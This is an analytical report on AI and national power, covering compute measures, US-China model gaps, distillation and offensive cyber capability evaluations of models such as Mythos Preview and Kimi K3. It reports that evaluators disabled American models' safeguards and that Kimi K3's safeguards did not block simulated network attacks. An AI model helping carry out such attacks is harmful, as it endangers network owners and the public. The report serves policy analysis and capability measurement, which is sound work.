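National Inference Compute is the rate at which a country can sustain output from AI models at a given quality. Inference means running a trained model, and the natural unit of output is the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. Chips waiting for electricity don't count because they can't contribute to sustained output. The quality has to be the same for every country because a small, weak model can produce far more text per chip than a frontier model. Higher memory prices or a change in how Microsoft accounts for its leases would not raise a country's score.

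Compute Mobilization Latency is the time between a government's decision to use computing for a national purpose and that capacity coming online. Pruet and colleagues propose this measure because a country might have far more computing capacity than its adversary, but spread across many private owners. In a crisis, that could be less useful than a smaller amount already well connected to the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

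Different measures of power can give different rankings. In a hypothetical example, Country A's computers produce 100 trillion tokens a day and Country B's produce 40 trillion, at the same quality. Each government can take over half of its country's capacity. Country A's government needs 60 days because it has to negotiate with many companies and secure their data centres, while Country B's needs five because it has prepared in advance.

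| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| National Inference Compute (trillion tokens a day) | 100 | 40 |
| Compute Mobilization Latency (days) | 60 | 5 |
| Output for the government in a 30-day crisis (trillion tokens) | 0 | 500 |
| Output for the government in a one-year war (trillion tokens) | 15,250 | 7,200 |

A ranks first on capacity and B on speed. Let N be a country's daily output, s the share that its government takes over and L the delay in days. By day T, once the delay has passed, the government has received

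s × N × (T − L)

tokens. For A this is 50 × (T − 60) trillion, and for B it is 20 × (T − 5) trillion. A overtakes B on day 97. B is therefore stronger in a short crisis and A in a long war, so nobody can say which country has more usable computing without saying how long the contest will last.

The example simplifies mobilisation by having all the capacity arrive at once. A real government might get 1% of its country's computing within a day, 10% within a week and 50% only after months, so a number for the delay would mean little without the share of computing it refers to. The delay is also hard to know before a government has tried. The Pentagon's difficulty in replacing Claude suggests it can be long.

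Neither measure accounts for what the output is good for, so a token in a birthday poem counts as much as one in a plan to break a code. The importance of computing capacity for power also depends on whether a country with ten times as much AI computing as its adversary could make scientific discoveries decisively faster, a question Pruet and colleagues leave open. If militarily important discoveries need far more computing than anyone has used so far, only the United States and perhaps China could make them, and National Inference Compute would be a good guide to which countries might. If they need very little, even small groups could develop dangerous weapons, and a country's total would matter much less.

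Mobilisation is still worth measuring because it may be cheaper to improve than capacity. To match A's output, B would have to more than double its computing, which could take years and be very expensive. A could shorten its delay by signing contracts, granting staff security clearances and holding exercises before a crisis. If that cut the delay from 60 days to ten, A's government would receive 1,000 trillion tokens in a 30-day crisis, twice as many as B's, with no additional chips.

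## Whether control of frontier AI will stay in few hands

Rivals have caught up with the leaders much faster in AI models than in AI chips. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, and one Taiwanese company makes nearly all the leading chips. Yet Chinese companies release models only months behind the best American ones, many of which anyone can download. How long a few countries and companies control frontier AI depends partly on whether a chip shortage eventually holds back their rivals' models.

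### Concentration from chips to users

AI looks very concentrated by some measures and much less so by others. Most of the figures below come from Stanford HAI and from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The share of downloads comes from *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu that cites the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

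| What is counted | Largest holder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture of leading AI chips | TSMC | Nearly all |
| AI compute by chip designer, 2025 | Nvidia | Over 60 percent |
| AI compute by country, since 2022 | United States | 72 percent |
| AI compute by owner, end of 2025 | Five American hyperscalers | 71 percent |
| AI compute by user, end of 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic | 15–20 percent |
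| Notable new models, 2025 | American developers | 50, against China's 30 |
| Downloads of open models, past year | Chinese developers | About 41 percent |

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each holder's share. The index is 1 when one holder has everything, 0.5 when two holders have equal shares and 0.1 when ten do. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an index above 0.18 is highly concentrated.

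The country shares that Segal and others quote date from May 2025, when Epoch AI put about 75 percent of the performance of the world's AI clusters in the United States and 15 percent in China. Those two shares give

0.75² + 0.15² = 0.5625 + 0.0225 = 0.585

The remaining 10 percent adds 0.01 if one country has all of it and almost nothing if many countries share it. Compute was therefore more concentrated than if the United States and China had each held half.

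Newer figures give a slightly lower index. Epoch AI estimated from customs records in October 2026 that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. These shares give an index between 0.53 and 0.56, depending on how other countries divide the rest. The lower index is poor evidence that compute has spread, because the older shares came from a database of known clusters that covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total, according to the paper behind it, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

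Smuggling makes China's share especially uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips into China with the computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of the country's AI compute.

Ownership of AI compute is much less concentrated than its location. At the end of 2025, Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, Meta about a tenth, and the other three hyperscalers, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, another 36 percent together. If those three held equal shares, the concentration index for owners would be about 0.12, which is below the threshold for a highly concentrated market. But the five companies' combined share has grown to about 71 percent, from the 63 percent that Epoch AI found for early 2024. All five are also American, so the US government can give orders to all of them.

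The index for chip designers is at least 0.36 from Nvidia's share alone. Google is the most serious challenger. Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped chips with as much computing power as 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Google still depends on much the same manufacturers as Nvidia, so its success makes chip design less concentrated but does little to reduce concentration in the rest of the supply chain.

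Good evidence about users is scarcer. Huxiu says ChatGPT is far ahead among consumers worldwide, while ByteDance's Doubao leads in China with 155 million weekly users. Downloads probably exaggerate the reach of Chinese models, because an engineer can download ten models and use none of them. Revenue understates it, because a developer usually earns nothing when someone else runs its free model. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

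### Who controls a chip

A country's share of compute does not show who would prevail in a dispute over the chips. Suppose an American company builds a data centre in Malaysia, fills it with Nvidia chips and rents it to a Chinese developer. The chips would count as Malaysian by location and American by ownership, but the Chinese developer would decide what they do. Malaysia could cut off the electricity, and the American company could end the lease or be ordered to by the US government.

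Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as the property of the cloud company, so OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in it, although they use a lot of compute. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, but Google rents much of its share to customers, and both companies use many chips to choose which advertisements and posts to show users. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory) together used less than half of the world total at the end of 2025.

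The location and ownership of chips matter most in an emergency, when a government might take them over, but their use matters more in ordinary times. A count by country also doesn't measure how many people inside the country make the decisions. The index for countries would be the same whether one company owned every American chip or a thousand companies did.

### How far behind the followers are

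Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. One can express a gap in scores as months by checking when a leading model first reached the follower's score. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, so Kimi was at least five months behind.

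Epoch AI found that, on this index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It also found that Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, and that every model at the frontier in that period was American. China's lag has probably shrunk, because the strongest open-weight models this year have mostly been Chinese.

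Other measures disagree about how large the gap is and whether it is growing. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). Brand and Lambert (2026) note in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that the gap has widened over time by CAISI's measure. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, put Chinese open-weight models four months behind in a report covered by Tom's Hardware in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the lag in hacking had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

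The disagreement may arise partly because developers can tune their models to well-known tests. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) mentions research suggesting that models may do well on Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, partly because they have been adapted to the site. It also cites a review that found invalid questions in several popular tests, with up to 42 percent of the questions invalid in one test.

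News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret. Stanford HAI put the American lead over China at 2.7 percent in March 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was around 3 percent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state newspaper China Daily.

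In March, Anthropic scored 1,503 points on Arena and Alibaba scored 1,449. The 54-point difference means that people would prefer Anthropic's answer to Alibaba's about 58 percent of the time. The difference is also 3.6 percent of Anthropic's score, but that percentage is arbitrary because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every score would cut it to 2.2 percent without changing any votes.

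The gap also depends on the task. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which cost 40 percent less than Opus 4.8 (Anthropic's flagship until June) and finished above it in Arena's text ranking, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week later by the British and American institutes, found Kimi K3 far behind the best American models at hacking.

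In one test, the models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, and the best American models got to step 28.5. In another test, the models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models were able to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

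These results were preliminary and came from a small set of tests, and the institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. They are still better evidence about national power than Arena's votes, because an intelligence agency cares more about breaking into networks than about which answer people like. Even so, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block the attempts.

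All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. If an American company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and a Chinese company releases an equally good one four months after that, the Chinese company appears to be four months behind but is really seven. Chinese companies may hold models back too, so the true gap could be longer or shorter than the public one.

### Why chips can be scarce and models close

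The cost of frontier AI keeps most would-be competitors out. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI illustrates what could happen if OpenAI and Anthropic keep growing faster than the industry. Suppose they start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple what they use each year, while the world total only triples. After t years their share is

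0.2 × (4/3)^t

which comes to 41 percent after two and a half years and 84 percent after five. At that point they could grow no faster than the world's supply of chips. To keep quadrupling, they would need worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth. Two companies could therefore come to use most of the world's AI compute just as their own growth slowed.

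Chips are scarce as well as expensive. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes how designers compete for a limited supply of advanced manufacturing, memory and packaging. A newcomer has to compete with Nvidia for all three. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as it could get from Chinese suppliers in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

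Despite having so few chips, Chinese companies aren't years behind, partly because imitating a result takes far less compute than achieving it first. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴, some 86 times fewer, to train Kimi K2.5, which was released in January 2026 and scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index. The Grok figure is speculative, but even if it were ten times too high, Moonshot would have needed less than an eighth as much compute as xAI.

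A simple model shows how a large shortage of compute can produce a short lag. Suppose the leader's training compute grows g-fold each year, and better methods cut the compute needed for any given result f-fold each year. A follower with a fraction k of the leader's compute then lags by

t = ln(1/k) / ln(g × f) years

If g is 4, which is close to the recent trend, and f is assumed to be 3, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is 11 months behind. Each further tenfold reduction in the follower's compute adds only another 11 months, so a follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute is 22 months behind.

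The same model suggests that cheaper training won't close the gap, because the leader can use the cheaper methods too and has more chips to use them on. The follower reaches the old frontier while the leader moves to a new one. The lag also depends on how fast the leader's compute grows, so a short lag doesn't necessarily mean a small difference in compute. If the leader's compute only doubled each year, the follower with a tenth as much would be 15 months behind instead of 11.

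The model assumes that followers learn new methods as soon as the leader does. If a leader used AI to speed up its research and kept the results secret, its lead could grow, as in the example of the three-month lag. Keeping its best AI systems unreleased would help, because rivals could neither study them nor copy their answers.

Open-weight models work against concentrated control of frontier AI. In response to American limits on chips, Chinese companies turned to dozens of open-source models built on what the German broadcaster DW calls "good enough" technology. But a copy of one such model, Kimi K3, does not enable a ministry to train the next Kimi or provide the chips to run a million copies. The ability to use nearly the best AI will therefore probably spread much further than the ability to build it or run it on a large scale.

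### Distillation

Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, less than the 11 months the model gives for a country with a tenth of the leader's compute. The inputs are too rough to put much weight on the difference, but American officials say China is so close because Chinese companies distil American models.

To distil a model, engineers send it many questions, save the answers and train their own model to give similar ones. Chip controls do little to stop them because they need only the access any customer has.

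On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had recently accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, The Decoder reported after the tests of Kimi K3.

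In talks in July, Chinese officials had already reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is indeed common, and it is not illegal in itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models, so the dispute is about permission and scale.

It is harder to tell how much of China's progress comes from distillation. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts also credit Chinese companies' efficiency.

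According to The Decoder, the hacking tests support the accusation against Moonshot. This makes some sense, because the public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, so their answers would give a copier few good examples of hacking. But Kimi K3 would also be weak at hacking if Moonshot had put less effort into training it for that. A better test would come when an American company withholds a model with a valuable new skill. If Chinese models acquired the skill as fast as usual, distillation could not have been the main way they learned such skills.

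How long a few companies can stay ahead depends partly on how followers catch up. If followers depend on distillation, leaders can lengthen their lead by limiting who uses their best models, though they would lose customers. If followers rely mostly on good engineering, limiting access would cost the leaders revenue and gain them little time.

### What experts expect by 2035

Foreign policy experts are split on whether frontier AI will remain concentrated. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* describes a CFR survey that ran from 30 April to 16 June 2026 and drew 362 responses. Respondents moved a slider between two outcomes for 2035, one in which two or three actors can build frontier AI and one in which dozens can. Forty-six percent leaned towards two or three actors, and 54 percent towards dozens.

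Respondents' answers clustered towards the two ends of the 100-point scale, and only 10 percent fell between 40 and 60, so an average would describe a view that hardly anyone held. Brandt and Segal suggest that respondents may disagree about whether more compute will keep producing better models, or may understand "diffusion" differently.

Age made a large difference.

| Age | Respondents | Expected concentration |
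|---|---|---|
| 35–49 | 65 | 61 percent |
| 50–64 | 64 | 53 percent |
| 65 and over | 95 | 32 percent |

About 57 percent of the two younger groups combined expected concentration, so the overall majority expecting diffusion depended on the oldest respondents. The younger experts may follow AI more closely, or the older ones may remember more technologies that began in a few hands and then spread. The published results do not show which explanation is right.

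The survey is a poor guide to what experts in general believe. CFR recruited respondents by email from its own members and from a network of foreign policy institutes. Of those who gave their details, 84 percent lived in North America and only 1 percent were under 35. Just 39 percent rated themselves familiar with the technical side of AI. Even if a sample of this size were random, the difference between a 46 to 54 split and an even split would be within the margin of error.

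The published description of the slider is also confusing, because the coding notes put "highly concentrated" at zero while the results by age count scores above 50 as concentration. Combined, the age groups give roughly the overall 46 percent, so CFR probably reversed the scale when it presented the results.

A bigger problem is that the question contrasted two or three actors with dozens and left out the numbers in between. Arena's top tier in March 2026 included six companies from two countries. A respondent counting countries would see two actors, while one counting companies would see six, which fits neither description. Two respondents could therefore expect the same future and move the slider in opposite directions.

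The respondents agreed more about what would change their forecasts. Over 60 percent said that nationalising a frontier laboratory, or a serious AI accident, would concentrate control, and 53 percent said the same of a conflict between the United States and China. More than 65 percent said that a major open-source release at the frontier would spread the ability to build such models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 a month after the survey closed and planned to publish its parameters eleven days later. The model came close to the frontier in Arena's votes but not in the hacking tests.

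## Whether AI capability has already produced strategic advantage

In a February 2026 OpenAI paper on international security, Pruet and colleagues judged that AI had not yet made a qualitative difference to the foundations of any nation's power, although they thought it was becoming capable enough to start disturbing international stability. Since then, AI has found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software and an attack on a proposed security standard, and American forces have used it in a war with Iran.

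These events don't necessarily change the conclusion. A good test result demonstrates a capability. The capability is in use once an army, agency or firm relies on it for real work, and it gives an advantage only if the user ends up better placed against a particular rival than it would have been otherwise. For example, a spy agency might use a model every day to search a rival's networks for flaws, but it has gained little if its human hackers could have reached the same information, or if the rival is doing the same in return.

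### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search that produced this and several dozen other findings cost less than $20,000.

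Anthropic also tested how often its models could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6, its next-best model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Some Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening for an attack and had a working one by morning. If outsiders can do the same, a state's hacking power will depend less on how many expert hackers it employs.

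These are a company's reports about its own product, but the British government also tested the model. In the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish the simulated 32-step network attack that Kimi K3 later attempted. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

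Other developers were not far behind. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February it cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both beat the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. When the institute published its results for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps on the simulated network. Kimi K3 did slightly better in July, but the best American models were far ahead by then.

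A short lag can mean a large difference in ability. If ability doubles every 4.7 months, a rival seven months behind has only a little over a third of the leader's ability at any moment. But the rival reaches the leader's present level in seven months, so the leader has to use its lead quickly.

Some security specialists doubt that Mythos Preview was so far ahead. The security expert Bruce Schneier says in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, on Schneier on Security, that it is "just not true" that the model finds flaws better than others do, and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. More than 100 specialists told the US government in June that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They wanted the government to lift its restrictions on the models, so they had a reason to play down the danger. The British results suggest that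 the model was clearly ahead in April at carrying out long attacks, but they leave more doubt about its lead in finding individual flaws.

### Who got access

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gave Mythos Preview to companies such as Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers obtained similar models.

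Governments reacted within weeks. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, called in the largest American banks to discuss the model, according to GARP, an association of risk managers. Euro-area finance ministers met to discuss it on 4 May. No European government had access at the time, according to The Next Web, and the White House had been blocking Anthropic's proposal to admit about 70 more organisations. *Japan, US tackle AI cyberthreats as megabanks prepare to access Mythos* (Sakamaki, 2026) reports that three large banks in Japan expected access by the end of May.

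On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries (WinBuzzer, 2026, *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks*). Ten days later, the US government ordered that foreigners be denied access to Mythos's successor, Mythos 5, and to Fable 5. The European Union's cybersecurity agency had already been invited to join the programme, but Outlook Business reports that it then learned it would get no access. At the end of June, the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American institutions (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*).

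That month, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that they expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence within months rather than years (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026).

Finance ministers met to discuss Mythos, which they rarely do for a single piece of software, so the model clearly gave whoever controlled access to it some structural power. Influence in Dahl's sense is harder to find. The US government decided which foreigners could use Mythos, but no published account shows another government changing its policy on trade, defence or anything else to get access.

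### From finding flaws to an advantage

The American government has used Mythos for both defence and attack. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign networks and protects American ones, had the model by April despite the Pentagon's blacklist, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the agency to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. Two people familiar with the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries like China or Iran, according to *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026). It is unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations, and neither the agency nor the company has confirmed the arrangement.

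Other agencies were slower. In June, government technology leaders said the White House had given them no clear direction on how to obtain Mythos and use it on their networks (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*). The theory of slow adoption predicts this sort of delay. By July, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, was using the model to check government code, according to Security Affairs' *CISA Deploys Anthropic’s Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code*.

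Senator Mark Warner made the most dramatic claim, telling a hearing on 11 June that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to the head of the NSA. An official later gave the Associated Press a milder account, which appears in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said the model had found certain flaws within hours during a joint test, but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. Either version suggests that a rival with a similar model could threaten American secrets.

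Finding software flaws improves a country's defences only if someone fixes them. In an update on 22 May, Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one release of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two releases earlier. Volunteers who maintain free software were much slower, and had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Some asked the company to send its reports more slowly.

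The picture had not improved much by early autumn. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), by a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, reports that Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings from its scans. Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 of them as fixed, and its dashboard listed 421. Among flaws that both Claude and a program's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. Humans had not yet reviewed most of the 26,153 findings, so the total is a better measure of the model's output than of the danger.

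How much a defender gains from a lead in AI depends on how fast it can repair flaws. Suppose a country knows of 1,000 serious flaws in its systems and fixes 100 a month. If a rival gets an equally good model after five months, 500 flaws remain for it to find. At 200 repairs a month, none would remain. A better model for finding flaws would not help a country that can't repair the ones it already knows about.

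Repairs to shared software protect everyone who uses it. Chinese banks and ministries also run Linux, so when Mythos Preview finds a Linux flaw and the maintainers publish a fix, China becomes safer too. Repairs give the United States an advantage over China mainly where the software is its own, as on classified networks. If the NSA instead keeps a Linux flaw secret to use against Iran, American computers stay exposed to anyone else who finds it. The agency once held a Windows flaw that leaked in 2017, and the criminals behind the WannaCry attack used it to disrupt British hospitals.

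There is therefore good evidence of a capability and fair evidence of its use, but no public evidence that either has put the United States ahead of a rival. The NSA could look for such an advantage by having comparable teams attack similar foreign networks with and without the model, then comparing how many they entered and what they learned. To measure any advantage in defence, the government would need to know whether rivals broke into American systems less often, or took longer to do it, after the repairs. Some of these figures may exist in secret, but victims may never notice a successful intrusion, so even the NSA could not be sure how it compared with China.

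### The attack on HAWK

In February, Pruet and colleagues listed threats to encryption among the discoveries that could upset deterrence, since an enemy who can read or forge military messages can cause panic as well as steal secrets. They considered it an open question whether AI could make surprising discoveries of that importance, and a partial answer came on 28 July.

HAWK is a method of making digital signatures, which computers use to check who sent a message or software update and whether anyone has altered it. An international team designed it to resist future quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review and reached the third round of the US government's selection of new standards. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much better attack on it. The work took 60 hours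 and cost about $100,000.

The security of HAWK rests on a mathematical problem that gets harder very quickly as it gets larger. In Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, two Anthropic researchers prove that an attacker can recover a secret key by solving problems of about half the size of the scheme's main parameter, n. If the work needed is 2 raised to some multiple c of the problem's size b, halving the size takes the square root of the work:

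2^(c × b/2) = √(2^(c × b))

If an attack cut the work of breaking an imaginary scheme from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, a computer doing a million billion steps a second could break it in about five hours instead of some ten million billion years. The actual figures for HAWK are different, and the attack on HAWK did not break it completely.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme from the selection the next day. Their confirmation is strong evidence because they had every reason to find a mistake. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) adds that earlier human work had stopped one step short of the attack. People might well have found the attack eventually, which makes the discovery less surprising, but it is just as useful to whoever makes it first.

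On the same day, Anthropic also announced an improved attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the cipher that protects most stored and transmitted data. The full cipher is unaffected. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a cryptographer's blog, describes the two results as very different in quality, so it would be a mistake to treat them as equal threats to modern cryptography.

Neither attack gave any state an advantage over another. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and Anthropic published the attack, so every country learned of the weakness in time to avoid the scheme. The result did show how cheap such an advantage might be. Many governments could afford $100,000, but fewer would have had the model and someone who knew what to ask it. An agency could gain a great deal if it found a similar weakness in a system its rivals relied on and kept it secret. By December the New York Times was reporting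 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research.

One might measure such a gain the way historians can measure the value of codebreaking in the Second World War. In February 1942 the German navy changed the Enigma machines on its Atlantic submarines, and British codebreakers could not read their messages again until December. Historians can compare Allied shipping losses in those months with losses before and after. The comparison is imperfect because the United States had just entered the war and at first let many ships sail along its coast without escorts. A similar comparison for AI would require a record of what a government could read before and after a discovery and what it did with the knowledge. The public is unlikely to see such a record for decades.

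### AI in the wars in Iran and Ukraine

The armed forces have confirmed that they use AI in combat, but have said little about what difference it makes. US Central Command, which ran the war on Iran, said in March 2026 that its forces were using AI tools to sort through large amounts of data quickly, and that people made the final decisions about what to strike. Claude was among those tools.

AI targeting tools can save a lot of labour. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Emelia Probasco, CSET, 2024) describes how an American army corps used Maven, a system that combines sensor data and suggests targets. In exercises, about 20 people did targeting work comparable to that of more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If this holds in a real war, it frees up nearly 2,000 people. But an army that picks targets faster does not necessarily win sooner, because it may run out of missiles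 or pick the wrong targets.

The war on Iran is a poor test of AI's effect on outcomes. The United States had far better aircraft, satellites and missiles than Iran, and would have expected to control the air without AI. In 1991 it and its allies defeated Iraq's army in six weeks without any system like Claude. No public estimate shows how the campaign against Iran would have gone without AI. The number of targets struck would not show AI's effect either, because a large air force can strike many targets without it.

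Ukraine fought a more evenly matched enemy, so its experience is more informative. Pruet and colleagues write that the war has shown how unmanned systems and digital operations together can threaten large weapons platforms. Ukraine's sea drones, for example, helped push Russia's fleet out of the western Black Sea. This gave Ukraine an advantage over a rival, but people steered those drones by remote control, so it is better evidence for the military value of cheap drones and satellite links than for that of AI.

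AI has a clearer role in the last stretch of a drone's flight, when jamming often cuts the pilot's connection. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), reports that software that guides the drone without the pilot raises the hit rate from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. At those rates, ten hits would take 50 to 100 ordinary drones but only 13 or 14 guided ones. These are estimates from people close to the fighting, and units may save the guided drones for easier or more valuable targets. The software is also small and specialised, unlike the frontier models Amodei has in mind. Russia has fielded drones with similar guidance, so any lead Ukraine gained has probably shrunk.

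Armies could learn much more by introducing a tool in some units before others. Suppose a brigade with AI targeting goes from destroying 20 enemy vehicles a month to 32, while a similar brigade without it goes from 20 to 26 because the enemy has started attacking more. The tool accounts for about six of the twelve extra vehicles. To show an advantage over the enemy, the army would also have to count its own losses and repeat the comparison some months later, once the enemy had adapted or copied the tool. Good wartime evidence is rare partly because commanders may not want to withhold a tool that seems to work from half their brigades.

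### Growth, productivity and pay

The economic figures for 2026 are public, but most of them mix AI with everything else that happened that year.

| US figure | Latest value | How much of it is due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the AI boom on total output | About 0.6 percent | All of it, by definition |
| Growth in the third quarter, at an annual rate | 4.3 percent | Some, through investment |
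| Growth in output per hour over a year | 2.1 percent | Unknown, probably little |
| Employees' pay and benefits as a share of domestic income | 49.6 percent | Unknown |

The estimate of 0.6 percent comes from *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) by Jason Furman, formerly President Obama's chief economist. Building data centres accounts for about half of it, after imports are subtracted. The rest comes from the accompanying stock market boom and could disappear if share prices keep falling. For an economy that normally grows by 2.5 percent a year, 0.6 percent is about three months' growth.

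Furman's 0.6 percent measures the effect of investing in AI. Building the data centres would have given the country much the same boost even if they had then stood idle. For AI to make the United States durably richer than its rivals, firms have to produce more with it, and Furman calls the signs of that "debatable and not large".

The productivity figures support this view. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour outside farming had risen by 2.1 percent in a year, which is at the low end of its range over the past two years and close to its average since 1947. If AI were raising productivity substantially, growth should be speeding up as more people use it. AI might be offsetting a slowdown elsewhere, and the gains from computers also took years to appear in the statistics, but neither possibility is evidence of a gain so far.

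To tell whether AI has given the United States an economic advantage over China, economists would have to compare industries that use AI heavily with similar ones that don't, in both countries. If heavy use were associated with an extra percentage point of productivity growth a year in the United States and half a point in China, productivity in the American industries would grow about 5 percent more over ten years than in their Chinese counterparts. The comparison would require reliable Chinese statistics and a common measure of heavy use, which uptake targets like Beijing's don't provide.

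The share of income that goes to workers is more relevant to power within a country. According to the International Business Times (December 2026), employees' pay and benefits are on course to fall below half of American domestic income in 2026, for the first time since records began in 1929. This share is lower than the 60 percent that Kulveit and colleagues give, probably because it leaves out what self-employed people earn from their work.

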